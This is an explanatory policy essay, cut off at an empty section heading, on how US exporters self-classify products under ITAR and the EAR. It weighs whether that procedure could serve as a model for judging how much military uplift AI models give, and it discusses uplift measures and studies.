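# Self-classification under US export law as a model for judging the military uplift of AI models

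## ITAR, EAR and the idea of military uplift

Self-classification is the practice by which US exporters decide for themselves how export law applies to their products. A company that wants to sell a sensor or design software abroad works out whether the product is military, "dual-use" (civilian, with possible military applications) or uncontrolled. It usually doesn't need an official to approve that classification before acting on it. If the company is in doubt, it can ask the government for a ruling, and if it classifies the product wrongly, it can face a penalty. AI developers and governments now have the similar problem of judging which AI models could help an army or a hacking unit do its work much better and which would add little.

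### Two sets of rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items. They rest on the Arms Export Control Act, in which Congress authorized the president to control trade in "defense articles and defense services" and to decide which items those are. The items the president designates make up the United States Munitions List. In practice the Secretary of State exercises these powers. The State Department (2022), in its reorganization of the opening part of the ITAR, explained that it puts items on the list with the Defense Department's agreement and that its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the regulations. Anyone in the business of making defense articles in the United States must register with DDTC, even if they never export.

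The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to all items in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world, with exceptions such as published information, the results of fundamental research, and items that another agency exclusively controls. Even a pencil is subject to the EAR, but that doesn't mean exporting one requires a license.

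The Commerce Control List separates the pencil from a supercomputer. On it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes items by their technical characteristics. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4A001, an example from a BIS guide, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment; a D in second place would mean software. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are labeled EAR99.

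Officials put items on these lists largely because of their military effect. In the policy statement that opens the 2018 act, Congress called for restrictions on items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. The State Department's standard for bringing new kinds of articles under the ITAR is "a critical military or intelligence advantage." Applying either standard requires a hard judgment about how much an item would help a foreign military. Exporters mostly don't have to make that judgment, because officials make it when they write an entry and turn it into something a company can check, such as a performance figure or a design feature. An engineer who knows the product can compare it with the entry without knowing anything about foreign militaries.

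### Classification, licensing and enforcement

Three decisions tend to blur together in discussions of export control.

Classification determines what the item is, regardless of who the customer is. The company usually classifies the item itself, working through the two lists in a prescribed order of review.

The government decides through licensing whether an item may go to a particular buyer. Under the ITAR, an exporter needs DDTC's approval for any defense article unless an exemption applies. Congress told the officials who issue these licenses to consider whether an export would contribute to an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely. Under the EAR, the need for a license depends on the ECCN, the destination, the end user and the end use, so the same machine may need a license for one country but not another. BIS also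 keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that exporters may not supply without a license.

Enforcement comes afterwards, when officials ask whether someone broke a rule. Even honest mistakes often aren't safe from penalties.

In 1985 Iran Air ordered three American-made signal generators through a German supplier and flew them on to Tehran. The airline lacked the Commerce Department license required for the onward shipment, and the supplier's invoice lacked the usual warning against diversion. An administrative judge dismissed the charge because nobody had shown that the airline knew it was breaking the law. A senior Commerce official overruled him and imposed a $100,000 penalty, then the maximum. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the department could impose civil penalties on an unwitting violator. Under this kind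 of rule, called strict liability, the government has to prove the act but not the violator's state of mind. The court sent the $100,000 penalty back, though, because the official had to justify the amount.

FedEx challenged the rule decades later. In 2017 BIS charged it with 53 violations for carrying civil aircraft parts to two recipients on the Entity List, one of them a Pakistani nuclear research institute. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only when the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle and then sued over the strict-liability standard. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), applying a test so favorable to the agency that the judges compared such lawsuits to a "Hail Mary pass". The case is therefore better evidence that strict liability is hard to overturn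 than that it is the best reading of the statute, although the judges did find support for it in the text. The dispute also shows why it helps to keep the three decisions separate, because the violations depended on who received the parts and FedEx would have been liable even if it had classified them perfectly.

State of mind still matters. Some violations require knowledge, and under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* for breaches of the 2018 act, prosecutors must prove willfulness to get a criminal conviction, which can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Congress also allowed Commerce to scale civil penalties to the violator's culpability and cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation as of January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting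 at all. Neither court case concerned the ITAR, but the Arms Export Control Act has the same structure. It requires willfulness for crimes, but the word does not appear in its clause on civil penalties. The civil maximum in that statute is $1.2 million or twice the value of the transaction.

A company that classifies its own products can violate export law through an honest mistake. Suppose its engineers conclude in good faith that a product is EAR99, and the company ships it without a license. The shipment is still a violation if the product matched an entry that required a license for that destination.

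### Exports that stay in the country

Both sets of rules treat sending something abroad, physically or electronically, as an export, but their definitions also go further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* definition, a company exports when it releases controlled technology or source code (a program in the form that programmers write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States. Export lawyers call this a deemed export and treat it as an export to that person's country. This part of the EAR definition does not cover object code, the machine-readable form.

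The ITAR version, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, applies to technical data about defense articles. It also counts performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum as US persons. Showing a controlled design file to an engineer on a temporary work visa, who generally is not a US person, can require a license even if she works in California. A company with international staff may therefore need to classify its work long before it has a foreign customer.

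### What military uplift means

The word "uplift" comes from AI evaluation. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), its most common meaning in that field is a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The paper recommends replacing loose talk of "uplift studies" with a full description of the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual, which is good advice for military questions too.

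Military uplift is how much better a given actor performs a military task with an AI model than with the best alternative it already has. Its performance without the model is the baseline. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) identifies three areas in which such tasks raise concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyber operations; and autonomous or semi-autonomous military functions.

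*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simple ratio as the main measure:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of the human with AI}}{\text{performance of the human alone}}$$

A value of 1 means the AI added nothing, and 5 means it multiplied performance by five. The value depends on the baseline. Suppose a team of military image analysts finds 40 of 100 hidden vehicles by eye, 80 with the software it already owns, and 88 with a new AI model. The uplift is 88/40, or 2.2, compared with the naked eye, but only 88/80, or 1.1, compared with the existing software. The second figure is the relevant one for military uplift, since armies rarely work without tools. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. Going from one success in a thousand attempts to four gives a U of 4, even though almost every attempt still fails.

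Researchers have measured uplift, mostly in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies, including ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its Claude Sonnet 4. In a computer-based study, AI access made 57 novices about four times as accurate, while an eight-person laboratory study found no evidence of uplift and a ten-person pilot was too small to be conclusive. In the framework's own trial, with 527 red teams (groups playing the attacker), uplift was below the danger threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons. These results do not transfer easily to an army's targeting staff, which starts from a much higher baseline than a novice and works on different tasks.

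Uplift differs from raw capability, since a model can do something very well and give no uplift because everyone who wants to do it already can. *The LLM Mirage* urges regulators to go beyond testing what models know and test what they can do, which would improve on current tests but still not measure uplift. One AI developer's safety policy does compare its models with what is already available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's threshold of "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)." That sets a baseline but doesn't specify how much uplift is material. Uplift also depends on who uses the model. A mediocre model might greatly help a militia with no engineers but give the US Air Force nothing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats capability as neutral in itself and locates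 the risk in what people intend and do with it, so it recommends starting any uplift study from an explicit risk model.

Military use is also different from military uplift. An army that drafts its cafeteria menus with a chatbot is a military user, but the chatbot doesn't help it fight. A model that no army has bought could still offer enormous uplift to the first one that buys it. The State Department draws a related distinction in the ITAR, under which an article's intended use after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether the rules cover it.

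Uplift can also change while the model stays the same. If a rival publishes a free model of equal quality, everyone's baseline rises and the first model's uplift disappears. Export law has a rough counterpart. Congress recognized in the 2018 act that unilateral controls generally work less well on items that buyers can easily get from foreign sources. The Arms Export Control Act also requires the president to review the Munitions List periodically for items that no longer warrant control.

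### Could developers judge first?

Export law already covers some AI models. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that a model can fall under a control list as software or as technology, for instance when a developer specially designs it for a listed item. General-purpose models fit that scheme poorly, and SIPRI warns that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The question is therefore whether the procedure of export law could be used without its existing lists. A developer would make the first judgment of its model's military uplift, as an exporter makes the first classification of a product, and the state would review that judgment.

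Self-classification is attractive because the developer has the model, knows how it was trained and can test it before anyone else. But an ECCN describes an item, while uplift also depends on the actor, the task and the baseline. A developer may know its model thoroughly and still not know what a foreign cyber unit can do without it. Export officials normally settle that kind of question when they write the control list, before the exporter gets involved.

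The exporter's first judgment is useful only under certain conditions, five of which matter here. First, there must be a published list to compare the product with. Congress wrote in the 2018 act that effective controls require "a clear understanding both inside and outside the United States Government" of what they cover. Second, the maker must understand the product. BIS tells companies that they need "a technical understanding of the item" to classify it themselves. Third, the maker needs a reason to ask when in doubt. Strict liability supplies one, and the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* section provides a way to ask the State Department whether the Munitions List covers an item. Fourth, whoever answers must be competent and timely, because a company with a customer waiting may otherwise stop asking. Fifth, errors must carry a real penalty, because otherwise the cheapest classification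 will always be the one that requires no license.

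## How a firm classifies its own product

The order in which a company checks its product against the two lists matters because one product can match several entries with different license requirements. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* sets out the steps.

### The order of review

A company first checks its product against the Munitions List. If an entry describes the product, the ITAR apply and the company does not need to check the Commerce Control List. This is true even of the catch-all entries, which cover unnamed parts of listed weapons. The flow chart in BIS's *CCL Order of Review* adds a check for other agencies with exclusive authority, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactor exports.

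A product that passes these checks is usually subject to the EAR, and the company then looks for the product's ECCN. It first picks one of the Commerce Control List's ten categories, such as electronics or aerospace, and then one of five product groups, such as equipment, software or technology.

Next the company checks whether its product is a type of military item that used to fall under the ITAR. The government has moved many of the less sensitive items to the Commerce Control List, where most of them are in entries known as the 600 series. Spacecraft and some radiation-hardened chips have similar entries, numbered 9x515. These entries take precedence over the rest of the list, just as the ITAR take precedence over the EAR. The company checks the items they name and then their catch-all paragraphs for parts. It goes through the other entries in the product group, one at a time, only if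 nothing fits.

A product that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List is EAR99. The company reaches that label by elimination and does not need BIS to assign it. EAR99 goods can usually be exported without a license, although they may still need one for a prohibited buyer, use or destination. An engineer who overlooks the right entry will also classify the product as EAR99, so the label does not show whether the search was careful.

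### The "specially designed" test

Many entries cover a machine and the parts "specially designed" for it. In ordinary English, that phrase would invite argument about what the designers intended. The EAR definition, in § 772.1, avoids some of that argument with a two-stage test, which exporters call "catch" and "release."

The catch covers an item if its development gave it the properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that the entry describes. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with an item on either control list, and on its own this second test would include the screws in a tank.

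The release covers fasteners, washers, springs and wire, whatever machine they are used in. It also covers a part that has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as a part of an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product already in production. A part also qualifies if the company can show that it developed the part for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or for general use with no particular product in mind. An earlier government ruling can also release a part. Only software and parts, accessories and similar items are eligible, so complete machines cannot be released this way.

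Suppose a company makes a shock-absorbing bracket that holds a radio inside an armored vehicle. The bracket is a part for use in a listed item, so the test catches it. If the company already sells the same bracket for ambulances, the test releases it. But if the company stiffened the armored-vehicle version to survive explosions, the two brackets no longer perform alike, and the stiffer one may stay controlled even if they look identical.

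A company that relies on a part's history needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. An engineer's recollection five years later isn't enough. The company therefore bears the burden of proof on this point even when it self-classifies, and it must start collecting evidence before it knows whether it will need it.

A few entries use "specially designed" to exclude items from control rather than include them. For these entries, BIS tells companies to apply the catch and ignore the release.

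### A VPN gateway from start to finish

A hypothetical company makes a VPN gateway, a box that encrypts traffic between a business's branch offices. The gateway uses 256-bit keys and can encrypt 200 megabits per second (Mbps).

The engineers begin with the Munitions List, which covers cryptographic systems for military or intelligence use. They built the gateway for commercial offices and gave it no military features, so they move on. If a defense ministry had paid for the development, they would have reason to hesitate, and the company could ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination.

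On the Commerce Control List, the gateway belongs in category 5, which includes information security, and in product group A, for equipment. It was not designed for a military vehicle or a spacecraft, so the 600 series and the 9x515 entries don't apply. The obvious candidate is 5A002, which covers equipment that uses strong encryption to keep data confidential. For the gateway's type of encryption, "strong" means keys longer than 56 bits. The gateway uses 256-bit keys, so 5A002 covers it.

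It is harder to judge whether the gateway is a "mass market" product, meaning one on general sale to the public. BIS moves mass market encryption products to a separate entry with much lighter controls, 5A992. Whether a product qualifies depends partly on how the company sells it and on whether buyers can install it without substantial help. This company sends its own staff to set up each gateway, so the gateway stays in 5A002. If the company also sold a smaller gateway online and offered paid installation, two competent people could disagree about whether it qualified, and they could not settle the disagreement with laboratory measurements.

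An item in 5A002 needs a license for most destinations unless an exception applies. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* provides License Exception ENC, a standing permission with stricter conditions for more sensitive products. For VPN equipment that counts as network infrastructure and uses keys longer than 80 bits, the stricter conditions start at 250 Mbps of total encrypted traffic. The gateway handles 200 Mbps, so the company can export it at once.

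That result could easily change. If a software update raised the speed to 300 Mbps, the gateway would exceed the threshold and the company would have to send BIS a classification request. It would also have to send one for a version customized for a foreign ministry, whatever the speed. The meaning of "network infrastructure" is also open to argument. BIS describes such equipment partly by its typical operators, including governments, internet providers and medium or large businesses, so a gateway for a dentist's office might fall outside the term.

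To classify the gateway, the engineers needed its key length, speed, sales method and development history, all of which the company had.

### Records and reliance on the maker

Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years, and BIS can ask to see them. A careful company also records how it reached each classification, including the test results, the version of the list it used, and its reasons for rejecting entries that nearly applied. This record is useful when the product changes, or when a change to the list makes the old classification wrong.

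Many exporters didn't make what they sell. A distributor shipping another company's gateway may have no way to measure its encrypted traffic, so BIS's *Classify your item* suggests asking the maker for the ECCN. BIS also publishes a table of companies that have volunteered their classifications, but warns exporters to check any ECCN they get this way against the current control list.

According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the US exporter is responsible for determining the status of what it exports, so asking the maker doesn't transfer that responsibility. A foreign company that wants to pass the item on must also know that status. It can use reliable information from the maker or another party, but must classify the item itself if there is none. BIS advises it to consult the maker and resolve any disagreement, and to request a government ruling if doubt remains. A distributor is also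 strictly liable if it ships without a required license because it repeated the maker's classification mistake.

Under BIS's exception for encryption products, exporters of the less sensitive ones may rely on the producer's self-classification. For the more sensitive products, they need the producer's CCATS number, which shows that BIS itself has classified the product. BIS explains that in either case exporters don't have to submit their own classification request or self-classification report.

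### Classifying without telling anyone

"Self-classification" covers several arrangements that differ in how much the government learns. Under the default, which is also the loosest, the company classifies the product and ships it if no license is necessary. It doesn't have to tell BIS that it has made a decision. For many physical shipments, the exporter enters the ECCN in an electronic customs filing, but not the measurements or reasoning behind it. A software download generally involves no such filing.

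The company has to prove almost nothing in advance. If officials suspect a mistake, they have to find the product, work out which entry covers it and show that the shipment needed a license. Strict liability doesn't help them find the error. BIS has no register of all the products companies have labeled EAR99, so it can't check one for labels that look wrong.

Firms can also self-classify some encryption products. Finished mass-market products generally need no report, and License Exception ENC lets US companies supply their own foreign subsidiaries without a classification request or report.

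### Encryption products: report, or ask and wait

BIS used to make companies wait 30 days for a technical review before exporting even encryption products of lesser security concern. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the wait with immediate permission for companies that registered online and agreed to file an annual report. The current regulations no longer require registration, but they still require the report. They divide most encryption exports into three tiers, named after paragraphs of § 740.17.

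| Tier | Typical products | When exports may begin | Regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Ordinary encryption products | Immediately after self-classification | New self-classified products, by February 1 for the previous calendar year |
| (b)(2) | Fast network equipment, non-public source code, network penetration tools, codebreaking products | 30 days after a classification request, but at once for most products going to listed, mostly allied countries | Sales, by August 1 for January–June and February 1 for July–December |
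| (b)(3) | Encryption chips and software libraries, non-standard cryptography, digital forensics tools | 30 days after a classification request, but at once to the listed countries | Sales of forensics and certain vulnerability-analysis tools only, on the same dates |

None of the tiers allows exports to a short list of embargoed countries that includes Iran and Cuba.

The annual report under (b)(1) is a spreadsheet with twelve columns, which BIS specifies down to the permitted number of characters. Six columns give the product's name, model number, manufacturer, ECCN and type of authorization, and a descriptor from a fixed list of 49, such as "firewall" or "videoconferencing." The other six cover the company's contact details and foreign components and factories. BIS's *Annual self-classification* adds that each product appears only once, in the report for the year the company classified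 it. A company with nothing new to report sends an email saying so.

BIS therefore receives the company's conclusion without the evidence. If the maker of the VPN gateway filed this report, officials would learn that the gateway existed and that the company had put it in 5A002, but not its speed, which decided the tier. Officials can still use the list to choose products to examine more closely. They might well ask about an item described as "network vulnerability and penetration testing," since BIS puts tools that can attack networks in a stricter tier. A copy goes to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, the home of the National Security Agency. The report hardly shifts the burden of proof, because the company can export first and report up to 13 months later.

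Under (b)(2) and (b)(3), the company must file a classification request and answer a technical questionnaire about the product before it can use the exception in most of the world. If BIS doesn't object within 30 days, the company may export under the terms of the tier. BIS can pause this period by putting the request on hold for more information or for any other reason necessary to classify the product correctly. It can also ask questions after the 30 days are over. A company that fails to answer within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, risks losing the exception for that product.

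This splits the burden between the company, which must explain its product, and officials, who must act if they want to stop the export. Officials also see technical details that the annual report lacks. For (b)(2) products, they later learn from sales reports how many units went to which recipients, though sales to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and free anonymous downloads are exempt from reporting. Many (b)(2) products still need an ordinary license if the customer is a government outside the listed countries.

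BIS treats a changed product as a new one, and requires another request, when the company changes the encryption itself or any technical feature that affects eligibility, such as speed. Patches, new names and routine upgrades don't require one. If the company only lengthens the keys, it instead sends BIS a short report before exporting the upgraded version.

A weakness of the stricter tiers is that the company itself decides which tier its product belongs in, so BIS reviews a product only if its maker recognizes that it needs review. If the gateway's maker mismeasures the speed of a 300 Mbps model and places it under (b)(1), the company never files a classification request, so the 30-day review never starts, and the annual report doesn't contain the number that would expose the mistake.

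### Advanced chips: controlled until shown otherwise

BIS decided that it could no longer start from the company's own classification for advanced logic chips, because the company shipping a chip often hadn't designed it. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and a separate company may then assemble, or "package," the finished product. The foundry has to know whether a chip falls under ECCN 3A090.a, which covers powerful chips for AI and data centers, but much of the information it needs belongs to its customer.

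Customers had a motive to lie. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes persistent attempts by Chinese and other buyers to evade the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies. BIS's earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the warning level and have another company combine it with others into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from examining the design file, which did not always show the chip's performance anyway.

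The 2025 rule therefore created a presumption. It applies to logic chips made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern processors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The license rules for such chips then apply unless the exporter can overcome the presumption by one of three routes:

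- **The designer's status.** The designer is "approved," meaning that US officials have vetted it, or "authorized," a provisional status for designers that meet certain location and reporting conditions.
- **The foundry's count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- **The packager's count.** A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

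The basic limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole packaged chip. For chips without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS doesn't ask anyone to count transistors. For each die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, it uses an approximation:

$$\text{approximated transistor count} = \text{transistor density of the process} \times \text{die area}$$

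If a process can fit 100 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 200 square millimeters counts as having 20 billion, which is below the limit. Two such dies in one package count as 40 billion, which is above it. The formula uses the number of transistors that would fit rather than the number the designer used, so it is a crude guide to performance. BIS accepted that inaccuracy in exchange for a figure the foundry can calculate from its own process and the die's measured area, without opening the design file or relying on the customer's honesty.

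The designer route restores trust in a company's own classification, but only for designers that BIS has approved. BIS initially approved 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. A foundry can accept what an approved designer reports about a chip's performance, though the designer's most powerful chips remain controlled. Applicants have to disclose their ownership and explain how they keep records, and officials review their compliance history and ability to prevent diversion.

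Designers temporarily count as authorized without applying for approval if they have headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls, and no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Their foundries must send BIS quarterly reports with the designer's identity, the products, the quantities and a customer-vetting form. This automatic status was to end in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application.

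BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed some of the routes to designers in places that need a license for advanced AI chips, to give the government more oversight of them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and applies according to where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. The Korean technology journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that both transistor-count routes are now closed to designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers located in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers are left with the route that depends on their own status.

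A Chinese-owned designer can't become approved or authorized, because BIS excludes companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country. Its foundry can therefore no longer rebut the presumption and must apply for a license, even for a modest chip. The rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

A foundry must treat an advanced chip as controlled until it has the right kind of evidence, whereas a company that sells an ordinary product can act on its own classification until an official proves it wrong. BIS also learns more than it does about ordinary products, though how much depends on the route the foundry uses. From vetting and quarterly reports, it learns who designs the chips and how many they buy. It learned less through the transistor-count routes, which it has now restricted, because the quarterly reports cover only authorized designers.

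The burden falls partly on honest companies. 이 reports that the users of the transistor-count routes were mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status. A small firm in Singapore that designs router chips may now have to satisfy US officials about its ownership and record-keeping, or wait for its foundry to get a license, even if its chips are far below the transistor limit.

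## How the government rules on a product

A company that can't decide how to classify its product can ask the government for a ruling. DDTC decides whether the Munitions List covers the product, and BIS decides which ECCN applies if it doesn't. Officials can also impose a control without a company's request.

### The commodity jurisdiction request

Under federal regulations (eCFR), a company that is unsure whether the Munitions List covers its product asks DDTC to decide. The regulation does not define how unsure a company must be, and a company that is wrong but confident will not ask. A company can also use this procedure to propose removing its product from the list, though the State Department must notify Congress at least 30 days before removing any item.

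The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) says in its *Commodity Jurisdiction (CJ) FAQs* (2011) that most manufacturers can classify their items without a ruling. Those that want a ruling must file a separate request for each item. DDTC prefers requests from the manufacturer, which knows the product's background and sales, and anyone else needs the manufacturer's letter of authorization. A pending request does not authorize export, so a company that wants to ship in the meantime must register with DDTC and get its approval. Asking therefore burdens a company that could otherwise have relied on its own classification and shipped at once.

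The company files Form DS-4076 electronically, with specifications, brochures and a history of the product. Under eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, DDTC then notifies the Defense and Commerce Departments and consults them, and in some cases it also consults other agencies and industry. If State, Defense and Commerce disagree, they settle the matter under "established procedures," which the regulation does not describe. DDTC decides whether an existing entry covers the product by considering its form, fit, function and performance, and the applicant's information about its design, development and use.

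DDTC must give the applicant a preliminary response within 10 working days. If there is no final ruling after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster processing, but it can't treat the silence as a ruling in its favor. The maker of an encryption product, by contrast, gets permission after 30 days unless BIS objects. An applicant who disagrees with DDTC's ruling can appeal to a deputy assistant secretary of state, who has 30 days to answer, and then to the assistant secretary for political-military affairs, for whom the regulation sets no deadline.

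The engineer Philip Karn went through every stage in the 1990s, when the Munitions List still covered encryption software. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that he first asked about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. The State Department answered in 18 days that the list did not cover the book. Karn then submitted a diskette containing the same code, and the department ruled that the diskette was a defense article.

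Karn appealed, and after about four months the State Department (1994) reaffirmed the ruling. His second appeal took another six months and also failed. The State Department explained that it controlled the diskette "because it is a product that can perform cryptographic functions." This last refusal came 15 months after his request. The officials had ruled on what the diskette could do. The rules did not require them to ask how much it would help a foreign army that could buy the book and type in the code.

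### "A critical military or intelligence advantage"

A product can become a defense article in two ways under eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*. First, it can meet the criteria of an entry on the existing list or have performance equivalent to that of a listed article. Second, officials are to add a product that the list does not yet cover if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control."

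The current test is the closest thing in export law to a test of military uplift, because it concerns what a product does for a military. An older version, which the First Circuit quoted in a footnote to *United States v. Wu* (2013), depended much more on the product's origins. A product could qualify only if it was specifically designed or modified for a military application. It also had to have either no predominant civil uses and no civil equivalent in performance, or "significant military or intelligence applicability" that made control necessary. The current test has no design requirement, so a product built entirely for civilians can qualify because of its effect. That matters for AI because a general-purpose model may never have been designed or modified for military use.

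The regulation gives officials only two factors to weigh when they apply the test: the product's function and performance, and how other nations control such items, including through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Form, fit and design history count when DDTC compares a product with an existing entry, but they are not factors in this test.

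The State Department does not specify how large an advantage has to be to count as critical, and the phrase "such that it warrants control" is close to circular. The department also does not specify who would gain the advantage or over whom, so officials could reach opposite answers about the same device depending on which army they had in mind. The regulation doesn't name any military task, or require a test or any other particular kind of evidence.

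The largest gap is that no factor directly compares the product with the baseline, meaning what users can already do without it. In the earlier example of image analysts, an official who weighed only "performance capability" would record the 88 vehicles found with the new AI model but not the 80 already found with existing software. The factor about other nations' controls reflects the baseline indirectly, because a buyer can often get a product from a country that doesn't control it. But it is a poor substitute for checking what is on the market. A country may not control a product simply because none of its companies makes one, and controls don't remove copies already in circulation.

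The vagueness is partly justified, because officials can't set a performance figure for a technology that nobody has invented, and a loose standard lets them act when it arrives. The wording also appears to leave the judgment to officials. It covers articles that they will determine "in the future," so a company classifying its product today uses the existing entries and doesn't have to guess what might be critical. If so, exporters don't have to judge anything like uplift on their own, even though they make almost every other classification themselves.

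The State Department said in January 2025 that it uses this standard to maintain the whole list except firearms, which can qualify because of their "inherently military function." It finds articles to review through comments from the public and other agencies, its own monitoring of technology, and requests from companies. A company's request about a single product can therefore lead to a change in an entry that binds everyone.

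### Classification requests and advisory opinions

A company that is sure its product is outside the ITAR, but not sure of the ECCN, can send a classification request covering up to six items to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS rules require the company to supply technical details, recommend a classification, and explain it using the technical parameters in the ECCN entry. If the company can't recommend one, it must identify the ambiguity that prevented it from doing so. The company therefore still makes the first judgment when it asks for help, and officials have its reasoning to check.

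BIS replies with an ECCN, including the specific paragraph, or with EAR99, and assigns the reply a CCATS number. The reply does not prove that the product falls outside the ITAR, because BIS assumes that the applicant has already settled that question. BIS warns that nobody may cite a classification or its number as evidence that the government has decided the EAR apply. This matters when the Commerce and State Departments disagree, as they did in *Wu*. Commerce had classified a type of microchip as dual-use in 2002, but State ruled in 2007 that one of the chips in question was on the Munitions List.

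BIS can't answer one kind of request alone. Suppose the company with the shock-absorbing bracket moves a bolt hole on the armored-vehicle version. The two brackets still perform identically but no longer have an equivalent form, so the bracket may lose its release from the "specially designed" test. The company can ask BIS to confirm that the change is insignificant, but BIS can do so only if the Commerce, State and Defense Departments all agree. They consider, among other things, how small the change is and what role the part plays in the listed item's performance. Judging that role is close to asking what the part contributes militarily, though the departments do this only for parts of items already on a control list.

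In January 2025, BIS added a paragraph that lets a developer ask the agency to confirm that an AI model is outside ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). The developer has to show that training the model took less computation than would be needed to match the most capable published model's average score on common benchmarks. Unlike the "critical advantage" standard, this test has an explicit baseline, but it compares computation and benchmark scores rather than performance of a military task. The Trump administration has chosen not to enforce the set of AI rules that includes this test, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Mayer Brown.

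Applicants can appeal a classification inside the Commerce Department. Karn could appeal too, because the government moved licensing of his kind of encryption software to Commerce at the end of 1996, and Commerce then classified his diskette again. James Lewis, the official who signed the letter, told him that the department would decide any appeal within 45 days and that its decision would be final.

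A company can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how it interprets any part of the EAR, or on whether a particular sale needs a license and is likely to get one. If the company asks about a sale, it has to disclose what it knows about the buyer and the intended use. A favorable opinion does not oblige BIS to issue the license later.

| | Commodity jurisdiction determination | Classification request | Advisory opinion |
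|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | DDTC, after consulting Defense and Commerce | BIS, with State and Defense in some cases | BIS |
| **Question** | Is this item on the Munitions List? | Which ECCN, if any, describes this item? | What does this rule mean, or does this sale need a license? |
| **Depends on the buyer?** | No | No | Often |
| **What stays open** | Whether DDTC will license an export | Whether the item is on the Munitions List | Whether BIS will grant the license, and whether another agency controls the item |

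Advisory opinions can still influence a whole industry. Mayer Brown points to three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on for the view that giving customers remote access to cloud software is not an export. BIS still has them on its website. These opinions have mattered more to AI developers, whose customers mostly use models remotely, than most entries on the Commerce Control List.

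All of these procedures depend on the applicant knowing its product and describing it fully. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, BIS gives a formal answer only on a complete application that contains all relevant facts, and an official's opinion over the telephone doesn't count as one.

### Controls that nobody asked for

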